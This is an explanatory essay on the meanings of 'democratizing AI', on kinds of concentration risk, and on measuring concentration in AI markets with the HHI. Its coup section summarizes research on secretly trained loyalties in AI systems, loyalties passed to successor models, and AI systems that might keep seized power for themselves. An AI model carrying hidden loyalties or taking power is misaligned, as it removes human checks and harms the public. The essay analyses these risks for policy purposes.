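# What "Democratizing AI" Can Mean and How to Measure It

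## Four things people mean by democratizing AI

Companies, governments and researchers use "democratizing AI" to mean several different aims, most often making artificial intelligence available to more people. Microsoft was using the phrase in 2016, and in February 2026 ninety countries endorsed a declaration with a section titled "Democratizing AI Resources". Some people mean that anyone should be able to download an AI system and run it. Others mean a cheap or free service, a public say in what AI companies do, or a share of the money those companies make. A policy can achieve any one of these aims without advancing the others.

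These AI products run on models. A model is a very large mathematical function whose weights, the numbers inside it, determine what it produces from a given input. Developers set the weights through training, in which a program passes huge amounts of text, images or other data through the model and gradually adjusts the weights until the outputs fit the data better. Inference is running the trained model to get an answer. A language model does this by calculating a very likely next word from the user's text, adding the word to the text and calculating again, as Rehak explained in *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2025). Training and inference both need compute, meaning chips and machine time. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough compute can run the model or change it by training it further. Everyone else has to send requests to someone who holds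 the weights. A closed model is one that outsiders can reach only through such requests.

Kornbluh (2026), in *Democracy should have the keys*, divides the supply of AI into four layers: chips, the cloud (computers in large data centers that customers rent over the internet), models and applications. Kornbluh, a former deputy chief technology officer of the United States, argues that a handful of companies control more of these layers than any technology companies before them. Gimpel, Brumund and colleagues, in *Democratizing AI For The Public Good*, count data as a separate layer. One layer can be open while its users still depend on a supplier at another. For example, a startup may download a model free of charge and then rent the machines to run it from a company that sells a competing model.

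### Use, development, profits and governance

By early 2023, Stability AI, Meta, Microsoft and Hugging Face had all said they were committed to democratizing AI, but it was often unclear what they meant. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) sorts the uses of the term into four kinds.

Democratizing use means making the technology easier for many people to use, as when people spoke of democratizing 3D printers in the early 2010s. Microsoft planned to put AI into "every application that we interact with", on any device. Lower prices and simpler interfaces help, as do better internet connections in some regions.

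Democratizing development means helping more people take part in building AI. For example, more than a thousand volunteers built BLOOM, a language model that works in 46 languages, in a year-long project coordinated by the startup Hugging Face and funded by the French government. Seger and colleagues also count sharing models, giving computing time to groups that cannot afford it, teaching programming, and offering "no-code" tools to people who cannot program as ways to democratize development.

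Democratizing profits has made the least progress in practice. It aims to distribute what AI companies earn broadly and fairly. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, has said that it would be a failure if most of the value went to a handful of companies on the American West Coast. But the most detailed mechanism in the paper, the Windfall Clause, was a proposal. Under it, a company would bind itself in advance to donate part of its profits in any year in which they exceeded a substantial fraction of world economic output, such as 1%. World output is somewhat over $100 trillion a year, so a 1% threshold would be more than $1 trillion in annual profit, which no company has ever earned.

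Democratizing governance means spreading influence over decisions about AI, such as whether to build or release a system, who may use it, and where the profits go. Meta has tried a version of this, running national and cross-border pilots and later a near-global process in which groups meant to mirror a population deliberated on contested questions for the company.

Democratizing the use, development or profits of AI concerns access, while democratizing its governance concerns who decides, and those people may decide against access. Seger and colleagues rank democratic governance above the other three because they think spreading AI is good only when it accords with the interests and values of the people it affects. They argue that a speaker who merely wants AI to be available to everyone should say "broad accessibility" instead. Philosophers disagree about what public control requires, and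 companies still talk about "democratizing" AI. For measurement, keeping the four meanings separate matters more than ranking them.

The four kinds are sorted by aim, though, and what people receive is easier to observe. Sorting by that changes the list a little. Use becomes broad access, which means that many people can get answers from a model that someone else runs, though the provider can withdraw that access, restrict it or raise its price. Development has to be split up, because a downloadable model, a programming course and a grant of computing time can't be counted in the same unit. Its most consequential part is open weights, meaning weights that anyone may download, whether or not the developer also releases the training data and code. People who have downloaded the weights still have them if the developer later stops offering them. Governance becomes public governance, in which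 people outside the company hold power over named decisions. Profits become distributed ownership of returns, in which many people hold a claim on what AI companies earn or are worth. Such a claim is more secure than a gift, which the donor can stop.

Public supply of compute and models does not fit any of these four meanings. Seger and colleagues count access to compute as part of democratizing development, whoever provides it. But a government that rents out chips below cost, or pays for a model and offers it to everyone, replaces the private provider, and it can widen access to compute, which releasing weights does not. The state can revoke access to a cluster it runs, much as a company can, and users and other citizens may have no say over the cluster. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Public AI* (2025) reserves the term "public AI" for systems that are accountable to the public, rest on openly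 accessible compute, data and models, and serve a defined public purpose. A government can run a large cluster without meeting the accountability condition, so it is safer to treat public supply as a fifth case and check accountability separately each time.

### Where the meanings come apart

Stability AI let anyone download its image generator, Stable Diffusion. Its chief executive, Emad Mostaque, presented the release as the alternative to "a centralised, unelected entity controlling the most powerful technology in the world". Seger, in *What Do We Mean When We Talk About “AI Democratisation”?*, finds this ironic, because one company decided on everybody's behalf that the benefits of the release were worth the risks. People can use Stable Diffusion to make art, but with easy modifications they can also use it to make damaging fake images of real people.

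With a hosted service, the company also keeps the model. Rehak says that owners of large models lease out access while keeping control, and argues that "democratization" here means only broad access for businesses. Rehak also likens large models to nuclear power, arguing that only powerful organizations can operate and control them, though I doubt the comparison proves that much.

A nuclear plant has a single operator, but in most countries that operator needs a license from a public authority, so central operation does not rule out public control.

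A public that gains power over AI may also use that power to restrict what people can do with it, as voters already do with speed limits, firearm rules and controls on medicines. In *Democratization*, Tang (2026), who was Taiwan's first digital minister, describes an online assembly that met in March to discuss AI-enabled fraud and asked for restrictions. Draft laws followed in May, and the legislature passed them in July. Tang reports that deepfake advertisements have since disappeared from social media in Taiwan, but gives no figures.

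Many people can benefit from an AI system even if few can use it. Seger and colleagues give the example of an AI tool for drug discovery, which few people need and which a malicious user could use to find new toxins. A small authorized group could run the tool, and the medicines it helped discover could still be available to everyone.

*What's Democratic About 'Democratizing AI'?*, by Acosta-Navas, Kugelberg and colleagues, argues that wide access to a technology is not good in itself. It discusses Meta's announcement that it was democratizing AI by releasing a language model to researchers alongside 3D-printed plastic guns and the Gilbert U-238 Atomic Energy Lab, a kit that parents could buy their children in the 1950s for measuring the radioactivity of materials, and which included uranium. Access to uranium is clearly harmful, and one such case is enough to establish the claim, but it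 doesn't settle whether wide access to any particular AI model is harmful.

They also hold that democracy is at heart a fair, free and equal procedure for deciding matters of public concern together, so access does not make anything democratic. This objection would apply even if the uranium kit had been perfectly safe and in every home, because no family would have gained a say in where the country built its reactors or whether it built bombs. If a company offers to democratize the benefits of AI instead, Acosta-Navas and colleagues reply that somebody must first decide what counts as a benefit and who distributes it, so collective decisions are still needed.

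### The phrase in 2026

The New Delhi Declaration came out of the AI Impact Summit of February 2026, the fourth in a series of intergovernmental meetings that began at Bletchley Park in England in 2023. The text published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists endorsements from 90 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, and from the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development. One of its seven themes is "Democratizing AI resources", under which the endorsers recognize the importance of "enhancing the affordability of and access to AI resources" so that all countries can develop, adopt and deploy AI for the benefit of their citizens. Here access goes to countries and citizens are meant to benefit from it, so a state could obtain everything the passage describes without consulting anyone at home.

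The endorsers also "take note" of a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, a voluntary and non-binding framework for promoting access to foundational AI resources and supporting local innovation. Taking note of the Charter does not commit a government to anything. Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026), in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, count 25 countries and organizations that endorsed the Charter itself. They credit the summit's work on AI resources with addressing the gap between countries that can produce AI and those that can only consume it.

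*Democratising AI in India* (2026), a background paper from the Indian government's Press Information Bureau published the week before the summit, defines democratization as making AI "accessible, affordable and usable" for a wide range of users. It includes compute, datasets and models as well as finished applications, so the definition covers use and much of development, but not who makes decisions about AI.

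A month earlier, Deshmukh, Kak and colleagues (2026) had written in *The India AI Impact Summit 2026* that the summit's democratization track could challenge the concentration of compute and data in a few large companies, or it could only offer more compute and a language model for everyone. They pointed to India's payments protocol, which is open by design but now dominated by Google Pay and the Walmart-owned PhonePe. The declaration's wording ended up close to the second option, since it mentions affordability and access but not concentration.

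Tang accepts that a fair distribution of compute is necessary but objects to making it the sole focus, which Tang considers dangerous. If a country owns powerful servers but the model and the rules for its behavior still follow the values of Silicon Valley or Beijing, it has only "distributed the terminals" of a central authority. Tang suspects that this might be worse than having no local compute, because the local machines let the central authority collect data it could not otherwise reach. This argument is strongest for a country that cannot alter the model it runs. With local compute and open weights, the country's engineers could retrain the model, and the dispute would then be over who there decides what to retrain it for. Tang proposes that cooperatives, advocacy groups and mission-driven companies audit AI systems, and that countries measure harms and refuse models that cause them.

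Researchers still work with the 2023 division. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026), for instance, is explicitly about democratizing governance and seeks ways to reduce unilateral decisions about AI. The term has also gained a political sense that has little to do with the others. Stan reported in *Sam Altman renews his ‘democratic AI’ pitch* (2026) that OpenAI's chief executive casts the AI race as a contest between democracies and authoritarians. "Democratic" in this sense describes the countries leading the race, so a company could win it for a democracy with closed models, high prices and no outside say in its decisions.

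### What an operational definition must state

A definition is operational if two people who disagree about AI policy could apply it to the same case and get the same answer. To meet that standard, someone who claims that a measure democratizes AI has to specify who gets what, from whom, and on what terms, and what observation would show it.

| Meaning | Who gets what | From whom | On what terms | What would show it |
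|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Anyone gets a copy of the weights | The developer | A license; the developer cannot recall copies | Outsiders download, run and modify the model |
| Broad access | Users get answers from a model | The company that runs it | Prices, limits and rules that the company can change | The share of a population that uses it, at what price and with which model |
| Public governance | A public or its representatives get power over named decisions | The company or agency that held it | Advisory or binding | Decisions that changed, or that the company could not take alone |
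| Distributed ownership of returns | Many people get a claim on profits or value | Existing owners, or a fund that holds shares | The size of the claim, and whether votes come with it | Ownership records and payments |
| Public supply | Researchers, firms and agencies get machine time or models | A public body | Subsidized prices and eligibility rules | Hours and models used, by kind of user |

The terms that count are those in force, which may differ from those announced. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its language model LLaMA only to academic researchers and others whom it approved case by case. Seger and colleagues recount that someone leaked the weights within about a week, after which anybody could download them. An observer checking what people could actually do would have recorded that copies were openly available, even though Meta's policy was restricted release.

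Most of the columns are easy to fill in for India's computing program. According to the Press Information Bureau, startups, researchers and public institutions can get time on more than 38,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation, from the government's IndiaAI Mission at 65 rupees an hour, nearly a third of the average world price. The last column is harder because the number of chips on offer measures supply, and only a count of hours by kind of user would show whether small firms got any time on them. The bureau does report uptake for AIKosh, the government's platform for shared datasets and models, which had 11,000 registered users and 26,000 downloads by December 2025. Those figures don't show what people built with the resources.

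## What concentration risk is and how to tell whether something reduces it

Concentration risk is the danger that a few actors will use AI to gain market power, make others depend on them, amass wealth or wield political power, with nobody able to check them. A startup that rents subsidized chips from the Indian government still relies on the foreign companies that design and make those chips, so whether the subsidy reduces concentration depends on how concentration is defined.

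People often treat all this as a single problem. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' views, has one entry for the "concentration of power and resources" among groups that own or can use powerful AI. In its example, the three largest AI companies gather a critical mass of data and sell it to the government for surveillance. Breaking up the three companies would increase competition, but the government could still buy the same data from thirty smaller companies.

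### Market power, dependence and wealth

Market power is a seller's ability to charge more than it could if customers had good alternatives, or to keep rivals out. In AI it comes largely from the cost of entry, because a company has to pay for chips, data and staff before it has a model to sell. The more a competitive model costs, the fewer companies can try to build one. *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (2026), a research review, reports that rising compute and capital requirements leave less room for universities and small organizations in frontier AI, the work on the most capable models. A company that operates at several layers can also raise a rival's costs, for example by charging it more for cloud computing. Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warns that dominant firms could absorb rivals weakened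 by a crash unless regulators act first.

Where market power ends up depends on how interchangeable models become and how much money it takes to build a competitive one. *Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) combines these factors into four possible markets. Interchangeable models that are cheap to build would resemble off-patent medicines, while expensive ones would resemble crude oil, which only very large companies can afford to drill for. Distinctive, expensive models would give a few companies oligopoly profits, and distinctive, cheap ones would let different companies lead in different specialties. Gahntz finds a risk of excessive concentration in all four markets, though at different layers of the industry, and suppliers of chips and computing do well in every one. Making models cheap may therefore not weaken the industry's strongest companies.

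Dependence means many people rely on the same supplier and can all lose the service at once, because the supplier cuts them off or breaks down. This can happen even in a competitive market with low prices, since ten thousand rival apps may all run on one model. Suppose 100 hospitals each run their own AI system, and each system fails on one day in a hundred, independently of the others. On an average day, one hospital is without its system, and its neighbors can take its patients. If all 100 share a single system with the same failure rate, the average is still one hospital a day, but whenever the system fails, all 100 lose it on the same day.

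According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), dependence could go so far that people need AI systems to take part in society and can access them only through a handful of corporations. Governments may be just as dependent, because they too rely on privately controlled infrastructure.

Wealth becomes concentrated through ownership. If AI does work that companies used to pay people for, money that went to wages goes to the owners of the AI and of the machines it runs on, who can reinvest it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that a small lead can widen without any cheating or special advantage if growth is super-exponential, meaning that the growth rate itself keeps rising. If two countries are on the same growth path, one a year ahead of the other, and both grow by 10% a year, the leader stays 10% richer. But if output in year *t* is 100/(10 − *t*), the follower starts at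 10 and the leader, one year further along the curve, starts at 100/9, or about 11.1. After five years they produce 20 and 25. After eight they produce 50 and 100, so the leader is twice as rich although it is still only a year ahead.

Nobody knows whether AI will cause growth like that. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* says that productivity and labor data are so far inconclusive about AI's economic impact.

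### Political power and the coup argument

Political power is the ability to make decisions that other people have to live with. Concentration risk is the danger that a company, a state or a small group could exercise that power without needing anyone else's cooperation. Money and market power help, since a rich company can lobby and a dominant one can threaten to withdraw its service. But neither is required, and a general with loyal troops may have political power without them.

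*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the research organization Forethought, argues that AI could allow a very small group to seize control of a state. Rulers have always needed many people to fight, run offices and keep the economy going. Those people can refuse an order, delay it, leak it or change sides, so anyone who wants to take power illegally has to win over enough of them. If AI systems can do the same jobs and will obey whoever controls them, the plotters no longer need to persuade anybody.

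This could happen in several ways. A head of state could openly replace soldiers and officials with personally loyal AI systems. An executive at an AI company could secretly train a loyalty into systems that the army then buys. Those systems could pass the loyalty on if they help build their successors. Or the leaders of one project could keep exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking and designing weapons. Running many copies of it could give these few people as much skilled labor as a large organization.

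There is good evidence that human refusal to follow orders matters. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* cites South Korea in 2024, where some military commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis and probably prevented something worse. It also argues that slow, large bureaucracies have limited what leaders can impose on a country, and that AI could remove this limit.

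It is less certain that AI can replace all these people. Soldiers and police do physical work, so replacing them would take large numbers of drones and robots as well as software. Surveillance, office work and hacking need much less hardware, so AI would probably take them over earlier. The forum post *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post Mythos* argues that Mythos, a model Anthropic considered too dangerous to release publicly, already reduces the number of people needed to cause targeted disruption. But a coup also requires governing the country afterward, which is much harder than disrupting it.

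AI systems need not obey every order, because developers decide what their systems will obey. Forethought discusses a proposal to train government AI to follow the law as well as its instructions. If the training worked, such a system could refuse an unlawful order, much as a human commander can. Someone outside both the company and the government would have to check that the training had worked, because secret loyalties are designed to be hard to detect.

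The plotters' AI must also outclass everyone else's. Cotra observed in *Could a company overpower nations?* (June 2026) that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had stayed within a few months of one another for the previous couple of years. While that lasts, a government threatened by one company can turn to another for help. But if AI greatly accelerates AI research, a few months' lead could become an enormous gap in capability, and the police and the army might have to rely on the leading company's AI to protect them from that company. The case for spreading capability rests mainly on this requirement, because others with comparable AI could resist the plotters.

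The plotters might also lose control of the AI systems they used. A participant in the online discussion *AI-enabled coups* points out that they would have to trust AI systems to seize power, and could not easily have people supervise those systems at the same time. AI systems with aims of their own might then keep the power for themselves.

### When one risk falls and another rises

In June 2026 President Trump said that the US government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Lichtenberg (2026) noted in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* that Senator Bernie Sanders had argued for something similar a few days earlier. Ackerman (2026) goes further in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, arguing that such a dangerous technology can't be left with oligarchs. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of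 Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposes all of this and says that every major technological revolution eventually brings calls for political control.

If a state took over a leading AI laboratory and spent the profits on public services, wealth would become less concentrated, but political power would become more concentrated. This is because the government would control the AI as well as the army and the police, and would no longer have to deal with a supplier that could refuse its requests.

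Anthropic has refused the US government in this way. The company signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, and in later negotiations it sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for all lawful purposes. After the talks failed, it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two legal provisions, restricting the use of Claude by the military and by contractors doing Pentagon work. In August 2026 a federal judge in California found one designation "unlawful retaliation", as Kelley reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026). A month later an appeals court in Washington upheld the other 2–1, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*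 (2026).

The outcome was mixed for Anthropic, but the government had to defend itself in court against a company that had said no. If the government had owned Anthropic, the company's managers would have been working for the government, and probably no one would have sued.

A company's independence from the state also carries a risk, because a company strong enough to refuse a surveillance contract may be strong enough to refuse a safety inspection. Cotra holds that private companies should not have the power of nation states. It is therefore hard to tell whether state control reduces concentration risk, and the answer depends largely on who controls the state.

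One risk can fall while another remains, even without a government takeover. In Gahntz's market of cheap, interchangeable models, model companies have less market power and European application developers prosper, but those developers still depend on large cloud companies and on hardware made elsewhere. A company could also spread its wealth by giving every adult in the country nonvoting shares, but the same people would still make every decision.

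### The case for having few developers

Some concentration may make AI safer. A regulator with fifty skilled inspectors can examine three developers closely but not a hundred. With fewer developers, there are also fewer places to steal a dangerous model's weights from. If each developer has a 5% chance of having its weights stolen in a given year, and the thefts are independent, the chance of at least one theft that year is 5% with one developer and 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, with ten.

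Developers that fear being overtaken also have a reason to cut testing short. Cotra considers keeping several companies at the same level so that none can dominate, but objects that a tighter race leaves less slack for the work of keeping AI under human control. On this view, weakening the leader could raise the risk of an AI takeover, in which the systems themselves escape control.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines an extreme version of the idea, in which the West merges all its work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. The benefits look doubtful. A merger would end races between Western companies, but regulation could also restrain them. Competition also sometimes helps safety, because rivals scrutinize each other's systems and publish safety research to look responsible. Pooling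 the West's chips might lengthen its lead over China, giving it time to pause, unless China responded by pooling its own. A single project would also attract more serious attacks, so its chance of losing the weights would rise above 5%.

A more basic objection is that a few powerful developers can capture their overseers. Inspectors need technical knowledge, and if only one or two companies have it, the inspectors must rely on those companies for information. Rival developers have the skill and motive to expose misconduct, but a merger removes those rivals. Forethought adds that a government has limited attention for AI projects, so the fewer there are, the more closely it will be tied to each. The government that employs the inspectors may then also need the project they inspect to succeed.

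A law could limit what a merged project may do, for instance by banning it from political lobbying or by letting many companies adapt and sell its models. Forethought replies that a later government could reverse such limits, whereas a company with competitors has to serve its customers to survive.

Forethought calls the overall question very unclear and guesses that a merger would probably do more harm than good. The capture argument is about incentives, and Forethought doesn't measure how often capture happens. Forethought also compares one project with several, which is little help in judging whether fifty developers are better than five. *AI centralization and the One Ring* suggests that multiple projects could ease much of the worry about a single dominant project. If that is right, a handful of independent developers might provide most of the protection, and adding more would mainly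 intensify the race.

### Four questions for any measure

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that neither concentration nor wide diffusion is automatically safe. It says that anyone who predicts catastrophe from concentration has to explain how influence becomes harmful and why the available ways of correcting it fail. A count of developers doesn't show whether correction would fail. The test below therefore covers both the number of independent actors and their ability to correct the leader, meaning whichever company, state or group holds the power in question.

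1. Does the measure raise the number of actors who can act without the leader's permission, and at which layer?
2. Can the leader take it back?
3. Does it let others block or reverse what the leader does?
4. Does the effect last as the frontier moves?

Concentration risk depends more on how many actors can independently decide to run a model than on how many people use it. If a billion people use a model but only its owner can decide to run it, there is only one independent actor. A count of independent actors also needs to specify a layer, such as models or the machines that run them, because a startup with its own copy of a model may still depend on a competitor's machines.

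Whether the leader can take something back depends on the law as well as the technology. Cotra proposes requiring AI companies to sell outsiders any model that they use internally. A company could still cut off a customer, but it would be breaking the law, so the access would be more secure than if the company gave it voluntarily. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers a project that is far ahead and might hand power back by releasing its models, and notes that this would be the project's own choice. Even after one release, the project could withhold its next model.

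People can be consulted on a decision without being able to block or reverse it. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) defines a unilateral authority as one that can decide without meaningful checks within a given area. A company that asks the public for advice it may ignore is still a unilateral authority, and the same is largely true of a company that lets the public draft rules but may veto them. The company is meaningfully checked when the public's decision binds it, or when somebody else can overturn what it has done, as the California judge did to the Pentagon.

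A good answer to any of the other questions may stop being true over time. Ten independent developers may become three after a crash, and a model that matched the best in the world in January may be far behind by December. An old model can still be useful for many jobs, but it offers little protection against somebody with a much better one. How long the effect lasts therefore has to be judged separately for each risk.

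The test is mainly about power. A company that mailed everyone a check each year would create no independent AI developers and give nobody a veto, but it would make wealth less concentrated for as long as the payments continued. Anyone answering the four questions therefore needs to note which risk has changed. The answers also don't show whether the change is good overall, since more independent actors can mean more people able to misuse a model.

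A public library is a simple test case. Suppose the leader is a large textbook publisher, and the measure is a town's decision to open a library that buys the publisher's textbooks.

The library can lend a printed book it owns without asking the publisher, so the town gains an independent distributor. It doesn't gain an independent publisher, because copyright stops the library from printing its own copies. The publisher can't take back a printed book after selling it, but libraries usually get e-books under licenses that may expire after a set period or number of loans, and the publisher can then raise the price or refuse to renew. The print and e-book collections might hold the same titles, and readers might not notice any difference until a license ran out.

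The town can't block or reverse what the publisher does with either kind of book. Residents may have a say over the library by electing the council that funds it, but they have none over the publisher, which can still change a textbook or stop printing it. The printed copies reduce the harm, since readers can keep borrowing the old edition.

How long the benefit lasts depends on the book. A novel is as good after thirty years, but a guide to tax law is nearly useless after ten, so the library has to keep buying new editions at whatever price the publisher sets. For printed books, the library reduces dependence on the publisher and slightly weakens its market power by giving readers an alternative to buying. The publisher's owners stay about as rich as before, and its editors still decide what goes into the next edition.

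## Measuring how concentrated the AI industry is

Economists measure concentration using market shares. The number of companies is a poor guide to how much choice customers have, because one company may make 90% of the sales while fifty others split the rest. The formulas are simple, but nobody has a full set of market shares for AI, and two datasets can suggest nearly opposite levels of concentration.

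### The HHI and the effective number of firms

The simplest statistic is the top-firm share, the percentage of the market that the largest firm holds. Analysts often add up the largest three or four shares instead. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) uses every firm's share, in percent:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) is the sum of the squared market shares of all firms in a market. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and a market split equally among four firms scores 4 × 25², or 2,500. Squaring gives large firms disproportionate weight. One firm with 40% of the market adds 1,600 points, while forty firms with 1% each add 40 points in total.

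Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the effective number of firms, which is how many equal-sized firms would produce the same score. If one firm has 70% of a market and three others have 10% each, the HHI is 5,200 and the effective number of firms is about 1.9.

Regulators use the HHI to pick out mergers that may harm competition. The 2023 US Merger Guidelines class a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated, down from 2,500 in the 2010 guidelines. The agencies presume harm if a merger raises the HHI by more than 100 points and either leaves it above 1,800 or gives the merged firm over 30% of the market. When firms with shares *a* and *b* merge, the index rises by 2*ab*, so a firm with 11% that buys one with 5% adds 110 points. Antitrust officials in the second Trump administration decided to keep the 2023 guidelines, according to Global Legal Post. These thresholds apply only to mergers, so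 a company that wins 90% of a market by selling a better product doesn't break them.

Knowing only some firms' market shares is enough to calculate a minimum HHI. By one widely repeated figure, three providers hold 88% of US companies' use of language models through APIs, the interfaces that let one program send requests to another. For a given total, the sum of squares is smallest when the shares are equal. For example, two shares of 30% give 1,800, while shares of 40% and 20% give 2,000. The three providers therefore contribute at least 3 × (88/3)², or about 2,581, to the HHI, and the other providers can only add to that. Dividing 10,000 by 2,581 gives about 3.9, so this market has at most about 3.9 effective firms.

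### Where the 88% comes from

The 88% is an estimate by Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm. In *The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise*, Tully, Redfern and colleagues (2025) put Anthropic at 40%, OpenAI at 27% and Google at 21%. Those shares give an HHI of at least 2,770, and at most 2,914 if a single company held the remaining 12%. This range is equivalent to 3.4 to 3.6 effective firms.

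In November 2025, Menlo and a research firm surveyed 495 people who make decisions about AI at US companies. Respondents reported what share of their AI work ran on each model. Menlo weighted the answers by the scale of each company's use and compared the results with published financial figures where it could. Menlo therefore estimated spending from usage. Its report calls Anthropic's 40% a share of spending but the combined 88% a share of usage. These figures don't cover companies outside the United States or people who use a chatbot directly.

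Menlo also has a financial interest in the result. It lists Anthropic among its investments, and Dataconomy reports that it led one of Anthropic's funding rounds and took part in the next. This is a reason to be cautious about Anthropic's 40% share, but less of a reason to doubt the combined share, since Menlo gains little from making the market look concentrated.

People drop the qualifications when they repeat the number. The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026) credits Menlo and specifies US enterprises in its text, but its summary line omits both: "Three providers control 88% of enterprise AI API usage". The article uses the figure to argue for open weights, and its author works at Reflection, an AI company that had signed an open letter supporting them that July.

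Langfuse's *State of LLMs September 2025* (2025) also shows a highly concentrated market, but it ranks the same companies very differently from Menlo's survey two months later, with a different company in the lead. Langfuse, which sells software for monitoring applications built on language models, put OpenAI at 55%, Google at 13% and Anthropic at 7%. Those shares give an HHI of at least 3,280, down from at least 6,890 a year earlier, when OpenAI had 83%.

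### Tokens, money, downloads and visits

Data from OpenRouter suggests a much more open market. OpenRouter is a marketplace where developers can send requests to hundreds of models through one account. It ranks models by the number of tokens, or fragments of words, that they read and write. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), eight of the top ten models by tokens in August 2026 had open weights, and seven of those came from China. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports that closed models from the four leading US laboratories had only 23% of OpenRouter's traffic by July, although people were using them more than ever. OpenRouter's total traffic had grown faster than their use.

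The 23% and 88% figures cover different buyers. Nearly everyone on OpenRouter is a developer who wants to be able to switch models. According to *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026), OpenRouter's data excludes large companies with negotiated contracts and AI developers' own consumer products, such as chatbots. The remaining buyers are the most sensitive to price and capability. OpenRouter's token use grew no faster than the token use Google reports across all its products, so these buyers' overall growth isn't unusual, but their choice of models may well be.

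People on OpenRouter also use AI for an unusual mix of tasks. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that programming made up nearly half of recent usage on the platform and role-play about 15%. The platform is also small, handling a little over 100 trillion tokens in 2025, about as many as Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry processed in the second quarter alone. Two of the paper's authors work at Microsoft and another is affiliated with Amazon, both of which sell access to models.

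Market share also depends on whether it is measured in tokens or spending. In mid-2025, closed models on OpenRouter cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens, compared with $0.23 for open ones. If closed models handled 23 million of every 100 million tokens at those prices and open models handled the rest, customers would pay about $43 for the closed models and $18 for the open ones. Closed models would then have 23% of the tokens but 71% of the spending.

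Thomas (2026), in *Market Share Analysis for Closed-Weight and Open-Weight AI Models*, considers four possible units for market shares: turnover, tokens, downloads and web traffic. Thomas, a competition lawyer, argues that companies deploy models in so many ways that it is hard to find data that cover the whole market and can be compared. Each unit leaves out something important:

- Turnover, meaning sales revenue, misses free use. It also misses companies that download a model and run it on their own machines, because they pay the developer nothing.
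- Tokens count a cheap translation and an expensive legal analysis equally if they are the same length. An AI agent, which works through many steps on its own, can also use far more tokens than a chatbot without being worth more to the customer.
- Downloads leave out closed models altogether. One downloaded copy may serve a million people, and another may never run.
- Web visits cover people who open a chatbot in a browser but miss requests that programs send through an API, which is how most businesses build AI into their products.

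Where nobody can measure market shares properly, Thomas expects the usual steps of a competition case to merge. An authority would look directly at the effects on competition, instead of first defining a market, calculating shares and then assessing market power. Thomas also calls for more surveys like Menlo's, though a survey by someone with no investment in the companies would be more convincing.

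How concentrated the consumer market appears depends as much on the choice of statistic as on the choice of unit. *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (Hale, 2026) reported that more consumers were choosing Google's Gemini, though ChatGPT still had over a billion monthly users. *AI search is fragmenting, ageing and filling with ads* (Constantin, 2026) likewise described a market that was both growing and fragmenting. But Fideres' *The A.I. Boom Is Following a Familiar Script* found signs of consolidation, because the combined usage share of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini rose from about 85% in 2025 to 91% in 2026.

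These findings are compatible. Suppose the three leaders start with 70%, 10% and 5% of a market and end with 48%, 30% and 13%. Their combined share rises from 85% to 91%, but the sum of their squared shares falls from 5,025 to 3,373. The second and third firms have gained share from both the largest firm and the smaller firms together.

Open weights complicate market shares further, because the company that built a model may not be the one running it. Demirer and colleagues found 14 open models with at least ten providers each. Suppose one such model has half of a market's tokens, split equally among ten hosts. Assigning the tokens to the developer adds 50², or 2,500 points, to the HHI, while assigning them to the hosts adds 10 × 5², or 250. The second method measures dependence better, because the developer can't switch off the hosts' copies. The developer's share still shows how many people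 would inherit a flaw in the model.

### Concentration by layer

The AI industry also includes the markets for chips and cloud computing. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* cites research by Gambacorta and Shreeti that gave Nvidia 90% of the GPU market in 2023, and the three largest cloud providers 74% of the cloud market. These shares are older than those for models and predate most of the current spending on data centers. The same arithmetic gives the minimum HHI for each market.

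| Layer and measure | Known shares | Lowest possible HHI | Most effective firms | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs, 2023 | Nvidia 90% | 8,100 | 1.2 | OECD |
| Cloud computing, 2023 | Top three 74% | 1,825 | 5.5 | OECD |
| Models, US companies' API use, 2025 | 40%, 27% and 21% | 2,770 | 3.6 | Tully and colleagues |
| Models, consumer use, 2026 | Top three 91% | 2,760 | 3.6 | Fideres |

Chips are by far the most concentrated of these layers. The OECD attributes this to high fixed costs, long development times and the cost of switching, partly because customers have already built software around existing chips. Chip design and fabrication are separate businesses. Nvidia designs its chips and pays the Taiwanese company TSMC to make them, and TSMC also makes chips for AMD and Google. A customer who moves from Nvidia to AMD therefore still depends on the same manufacturer.

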